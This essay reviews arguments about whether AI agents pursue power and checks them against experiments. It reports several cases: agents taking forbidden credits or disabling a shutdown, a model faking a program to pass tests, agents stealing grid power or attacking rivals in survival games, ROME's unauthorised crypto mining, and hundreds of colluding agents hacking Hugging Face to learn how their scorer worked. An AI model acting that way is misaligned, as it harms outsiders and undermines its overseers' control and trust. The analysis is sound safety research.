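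Adding other people to the model can make seizing resources the best choice more often or less often. Suppose an agent can either buy a small field, which leaves two possible outcomes, or seize a large one, which leaves three. If the five outcomes have random rewards, seizing is best three times in five. Now suppose that leaving the neighbors in peace makes two more outcomes possible, because the agent could hire them or learn from them. Buying is then best four times in seven. Whether conquest adds or removes options depends on what the conquered people could have done for the conqueror, which can't be determined from the theorem.

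One of the paper's examples shows that keeping options open can even protect things. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it tends to avoid breaking the vase right away, because it can still break the vase later but can't undo the damage. The same reasoning gives an agent some reason not to wipe out a people it might one day need. This protection is limited, though, because the robot is only postponing the decision about whether to break the vase.

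### A dormitory for counting sheep

Thorstad uses the counting argument's own reasoning against it by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

At the robot's fork, this amounts to replacing the closet behind the left door with a dormitory of nine beds. Nine of the twelve places to end up are now in the dormitory, so the left door is best three times in four. If the original count showed that most agents avoid shutdown, then by the same reasoning most agents would now choose to stay in the dormitory forever.

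Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two bad choices. They can accept the result, but then we could easily remove the danger by giving every AI a large enough dormitory. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the beds are much the same and value them alike. He sympathizes with that answer, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument, because if nine similar beds count as one, we can no longer predict where an agent will go by counting the places open to it.

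The answer about similar beds seems right, and part of the original worry survives. A robot that wants to make paperclips makes none in the dormitory, whichever bed it chooses, and none in the closet, so it has the same reason to avoid both. But this answer depends on knowing that the robot wants something outside the dormitory, whereas the theorem was supposed to let us predict what agents do without knowing what they want.

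### Values that nobody shuffled

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines an agent at a fork like the robot's that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. This agent will shut itself down, even though most ways of shuffling its values would make it avoid shutdown.

Thorstad uses an example to answer the objection that the agent was lucky, since it could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the possible arrangements of those numbers favor robbery. If we add the options of blackmailing and murdering her, three-quarters of the arrangements favor a crime, and with 99 possible crimes, 99% would. Yet the extra options make him no more likely to commit a crime, because his parents, genes and upbringing did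 not shape his values at random. He thinks a superintelligent agent with decent training would also be unlikely to end up with monstrous values, however many monstrous options it had.

Turner and colleagues already acknowledge in their paper that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. In later work that Clark (2026) summarizes in *The Veto Variable*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar replaced the full set of shuffled goals with the goals an agent could have learned that fit its training. They argued that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This count is more realistic, but it still assumes that training favors no particular goal among those that fit.

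Thorstad is right that the count doesn't give the probability that a real AI will seek power. But his comparison with himself gives machines too much credit. He knows his own values fairly well, and we have thousands of years of experience with how people turn out. He accepts that modern AI systems are hard to interpret and that a misaligned one might hide its goals. The less we know about a system's values, the more we have to rely on what it would do under most possible values, though what counts as "most" depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

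### Biases, not guarantees

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined how a rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. He concluded that random desires bias the agent toward certain choices but guarantee none. As Clark quotes him, he found a bias toward preserving one's own desires and a bias toward "choices which afford more choices later on". He found no bias toward survival, and said we should not give an agent "better than even odds" of choosing to promote its own survival.

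Whether most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown depends heavily on how one divides up the outcomes, so this need not contradict Turner and colleagues, who found that most do. In the robot's fork, the robot shut down in one outcome and kept running in three. But the world goes on after a shutdown, and an agent may care a great deal about how. If we count three different futures for the world after the shutdown, and let the robot choose among them as it shuts down, the advantage of surviving disappears.

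Gallow also doubts that a bias toward keeping options open leads to conquest. According to Thorstad, he argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without trying to make them as secure as possible, as most people with savings do.

Clark replies to Gallow without drawing goals at random. If an agent has a goal that takes time to finish, and people can cancel it, their power to do so lowers the goal's expected success. This is true of any such goal, provided the agent regards the goal as settled, the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who can cancel it, and the agent doesn't think they would cancel it for good reasons. An agent unsure of its goal might want people to keep the power to correct it.

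Clark admits that this shows only the direction of the agent's incentive. The agent has an incentive to weaken human control if it can come out ahead by doing so, and what he calls a regret if it can't. It might remove the people, comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence them, depending on what it would have to give up for each. An agent that valued human welfare would have no reason to kill anyone, but could still arrange things so that nobody ever used the power to stop it. The Inca puppet rulers in Peru similarly kept their authority as a formality.

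### When nearly everything is within reach

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the most useful answer to the skeptics, responding to Gallow and to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney agrees with much of their criticism, including that the existing theorems rely on special assumptions, such as Turner and colleagues' running total of rewards or the separate regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. But he points out that the critics have mostly found a lack of support for the thesis, which doesn't show that it is false.

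His own model has fewer assumptions. An agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and eventually it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. It cares only about which outcome it reaches. To represent our ignorance of its goals, he draws its values at random in a way that favors no outcome in advance and rules out no set of values. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he also proves that neither power nor any other such goal can rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, we can't predict an agent's choice from the pursuit of power unless we know something about what it wants.

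Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can play safe and choose between two of them, or it can try to seize control. The attempt succeeds half the time, and the agent can then choose any of the ten. If the attempt fails, the agent gets nothing.

Suppose ten fanatics each value a different one of the outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0. For eight of them, the safe plan is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 0.5, so they gamble. The other two can get what they want safely. Now suppose ten easygoing agents each dislike a different one of the outcomes and value all the others at 1. They can all get 1 by playing safe, so none of them gambles. Both groups know which plan could bring more control, but their choices depend on how much they would gain from that control.

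The prediction becomes stronger as the chance of success rises. An agent that values its favorite outcome at 1 and the better of the two safe ones at 0.9 would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of success but accept one with a 95% chance. When success is certain, no agent in the example can do worse by taking control, and any agent whose favorite is not among the two safe outcomes does better. This is why Tarsney thinks that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The same pattern appears in the settler's calculation, where a high chance of winning and small losses from fighting left scruples as the only reason not to attack.

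An agent that rules people permanently can't bring about every outcome, because it can't also let them go on governing themselves. Some agents might want people to govern themselves, and for those agents, taking control removes the best option. Tarsney's result is about agents whose goals we know nothing about, so it doesn't rule out building one with this goal. He says he is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, because aligning AI reliably may or may not turn out to be hard.

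*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI with enormous ability would not necessarily take everything it could. An AI that expects to keep collecting from people has reason to leave them enough to stay productive, just as a ruler who plans to keep taxing a village has reason not to burn it. If the AI also needs something that people can refuse to produce, such as zinc, it may lose more by stealing than it gains.

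In the same analysis, an AI that enslaves people acts like a rational slave-owner and keeps them productive for the same reason. The Spanish crown treated the villages under the mita in roughly this way. People can keep enough to live on and still lose all control of their future, so the economic argument limits how much an AI would steal without ruling out the disempowerment in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The argument also gives little reassurance about an AI that has no use for what people produce, which would have little reason to steal from them but might do them great harm as a side effect of something else.

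### Where the colonial cases fit

Colonial history illustrates Goal Realization well, since silver could pay for a king's wars or a Jesuit college. But the cases come largely from one set of connected markets, so they cover much less than the "wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" in Bostrom's sentence. Turner and colleagues' model covers any goal that a reward function can express, but it includes no other agents to take resources from.

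The colonial record also contains many cases of Goal Pursuit, but it leaves out the people who stayed at home, so we can't use it to work out how common Goal Pursuit is among capable agents. Pursuing land doesn't necessarily mean seizing it, since William Penn tried to buy land and his sons got it by fraud.

Thorstad's bank example, applied to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, leaves out how people treat outsiders. Most people don't rob banks, but a bank is in their own society, among people whose rights they recognize. Many of the Spaniards who looted the treasure houses of Tenochtitlan had probably never robbed a church in Seville. The Dutch in Banda and the Māori invaders of the Chatham Islands each destroyed or enslaved most of a people in pursuit of nutmeg, land or labor. None of these invaders disempowered humanity, but the Moriori lost nearly everything. A person's good behavior at home is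 therefore weak evidence of how he would treat outsiders who had something he wanted.

But the Moriori also needed land and food, and they chose to offer peace although they outnumbered the invaders. The usefulness of the islands therefore can't explain why only one of the two peoples was willing to kill for them. The difference lay largely in what each would do to other people, which is the step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Historians can study how much weight particular conquerors gave to the people in their way, but the findings apply only to those conquerors. The weight that an AI gives to people depends on how its makers train it, and we can learn about that only by studying AI systems.

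## What AI systems have done when resources would help them

Researchers have begun to test AI agents by giving them a task, some tools and an opportunity to take something that isn't theirs. An agent here is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. In the most realistic tests, agents rarely took anything they shouldn't have. When they did, it was usually to help them finish the task.

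An agent may take a resource for at least three reasons. It may have worked out that the resource would help with its task, which is instrumental reasoning, in which case it should ignore resources it has no use for. It may be imitating how people behave in the text it learned from, in which case it may act differently when someone words the same situation differently. Or training may have rewarded similar actions, leaving it with a habit that should persist even where it no longer helps.

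### Useful shortcuts and useless ones

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office worker might do. In one, a team is running out of credits for its cloud service. The agent can cut costs and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. Other shortcuts include using an account with more computing power and disabling a scheduled shutdown.

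The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Four of the versions show when they took it (the last two counts are calculated from the reported percentages):

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, proper route open | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, proper route blocked | 37 |
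| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last row is close to an ideal test for greed. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have taken them whenever it had permission, but the agents almost never took the shortcut when it was useless. When the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took exactly 500. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the proper route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, so most of them accepted reporting as a substitute.

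This is good evidence of instrumental reasoning about a particular task. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed each shortcut to help with the task. A stronger test would give agents many unrelated goals and check whether they sought the same resources. Earlier tests, such as InstrumentalEval in 2025, often covered only one kind of behavior or put the model under special pressure.

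Usefulness also doesn't explain why some models took the shortcut much more often than others. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The credits would have been just as useful to GPT-5.5, which faced the same shortage, but it followed the rule, reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found that AI agents rarely gained resources, gave themselves extra powers or resisted being stopped when the task didn't require it. The study put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and had them complete 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for such behavior, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40 of them. After correction, the rate was 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.5% or less for every other model. The judge's average score for acquiring resources, before correction,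 was 0.87%.

Even the Gemini figure probably overstates power-seeking. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions, guessing from their names what they involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination rather than strategy.

Some agents were more likely to cheat than to gather resources. When GPT-5-mini couldn't build a database program, it wrote a fake one that returned the answers the automatic tests required.

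But these tasks gave the agents little reason to gather resources. Each allowed at most 25 steps, and an agent setting up a server in 25 steps has no use for a second computer. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents for days or weeks, which might be long enough for extra resources to help. They also told the judge not to flag some unneeded uses of administrator powers if these were standard practice, so the judge may have missed some cases.

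### Hungry agents and full batteries

Some agents behave much worse in games about survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they used up energy and died when it ran out. The instructions set no goal but mentioned that an agent could kill another for its energy. In the harshest version, two agents started with little energy and there was no more to find. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%.

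Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up a survival instinct from human writing. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", which fits their explanation well. The sentence didn't change how much energy an attack would bring, so if the model were only calculating energy, its attack rate would have stayed the same.

The experiment was small, though. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five to one. A difference that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the sentence. Any survival instinct the models had was also often weak. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini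 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested whether agents would take more than they needed. In its game, four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. In one version, every agent started with enough power to last the whole game.

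Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid anyway, on average 19.7 times per game. That comes to about 197 units per game, although the four agents needed only 52 in total and already had enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped it.

Qwen clearly fails the test of stopping when its goal is met. That could be greed, but Qwen may also have lost track of how much it needed, like the volunteers who earned too much chocolate. Need did affect its behavior somewhat, since Qwen tapped the grid 31.3 times per game when power was scarce. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) also found that language models lose track of limits, with runaway maximizing in simple biological and economic tasks.

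Mohammadi and Yavari then added messages telling the agent that it felt guilty after tapping the grid, or satisfied after cooperating. With these messages, Qwen tapped the grid in 13% of turns when power was scarce, down from 60%, even though the messages didn't make power any less useful. Qwen may have been acting as a guilty person would, or it may have read the messages as an instruction to stop.

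Surplus in such games is a poor measure of greed without information about the agent's plans. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulates whole communities of agents, counts efforts to gain a surplus beyond short-term survival as power-seeking. That definition would cover saving money to open a bakery.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In late 2025 an Alibaba-affiliated team published *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about an AI agent called ROME. During training, ROME had diverted some of the team's processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the team at first thought the activity was an ordinary security breach.

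Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked ROME's attempt to warnings about convergent instrumental goals. Money is useful for many goals, but the mining was instrumental only if ROME had a use for the money, and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped with its training tasks.

The team itself attributes the behavior more to training. ROME was learning by reinforcement, trying different actions and receiving rewards for good results. Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* reports that the behavior emerged as the agent explored ways to interact with its surroundings, and that it recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. Imitation could also have contributed, since people have written a great deal about using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

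The tests for greed don't settle this case, because the team stopped ROME after security alarms went off and nobody learned whether it would have spent the money or stopped at some amount. The case shows that an agent can acquire a general-purpose resource without an evolved appetite for it, but it is weak evidence that the agent had a plan for using the resource.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

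The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, left a much fuller record of their reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program, but many of these tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

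The AI systems already knew how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI was not checking their methods, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

While attacking Hugging Face, the agents gained passwords, control of some of its servers and access to private records. Almost any intruder would find these useful, but the agents valued them mostly for what they might reveal about the scorer. Two agents behaved as if they wanted resources as a means to an end. One, a main organizer, appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up no connection to the programs in its test, although its record ends soon afterwards. The other gave up an experiment because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

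One agent did treat access as worth exploring more generally. It found login details for a cloud computing service and reasoned that nobody had forbidden using them outside Hugging Face. This could show an interest in keeping options open, or it could be the start of taking more than it needed.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, which neither greed nor self-preservation explains well. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognized it was unethical and outside their task. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, at least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

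The investigators read the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than actions alone. But they had only six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long records, and relied heavily on AI systems to analyze them. They warn that these systems made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behavior arose in training.

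### Weighing the three explanations

Instrumental reasoning has the best experimental support, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied whether a shortcut was useful while always permitting it. The Hugging Face agents also explained their actions as means to an end. But instrumental reasoning explains only why they took particular things, not why passing a test mattered enough to them to attack another company.

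An agent rewarded for thousands of passing scores during training may have learned to pursue them even when nobody would want it to. Training may also explain the teamwork. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

None of this proves that training rewarded the cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations into whether specific training runs reinforced such behavior. An experiment that gives agents full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible could also help. An agent that cheats only to get the marks should then report the problem, while one with a habit of cheating might continue.

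Imitation of humans has the weakest independent evidence, most of it from games in which a few words changed what a model did. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models' misbehavior when their survival was at stake correlated with a self-preservation trait resembling the human one. But a model that wanted to keep running so that it could finish its work might also misbehave under threat and score high on that trait. The Hugging Face agents wrote about "sacrifice" and "permadeath" like characters in a war story, but they may have picked up only the vocabulary of such stories.

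The explanations can also be true at the same time. Human writing may give an agent the idea of stealing credits, and the agent may keep the idea because similar tricks earned rewards, and use it only where it works. An experiment that changes one of these factors can show that it matters without ruling out the others.

### How far this is from conquest

These agents show a modest form of Goal Pursuit, since they sometimes sought things that would help them finish a task. Nothing they did comes close to the Dutch conquest of Banda, let alone Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents at Hugging Face had access for a few days before the company shut them out, and they didn't try to rule anyone.

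The small gains are only partly reassuring, because the agents' tasks were small too. An agent whose goal is to pass one test has little use for a second company's servers once it has worked out how the test is scored. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with an agent that has years to work and a goal it can never complete.

The agents' treatment of outsiders is more worrying than the amount they took. They attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their test, on the chance that it held a clue. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.
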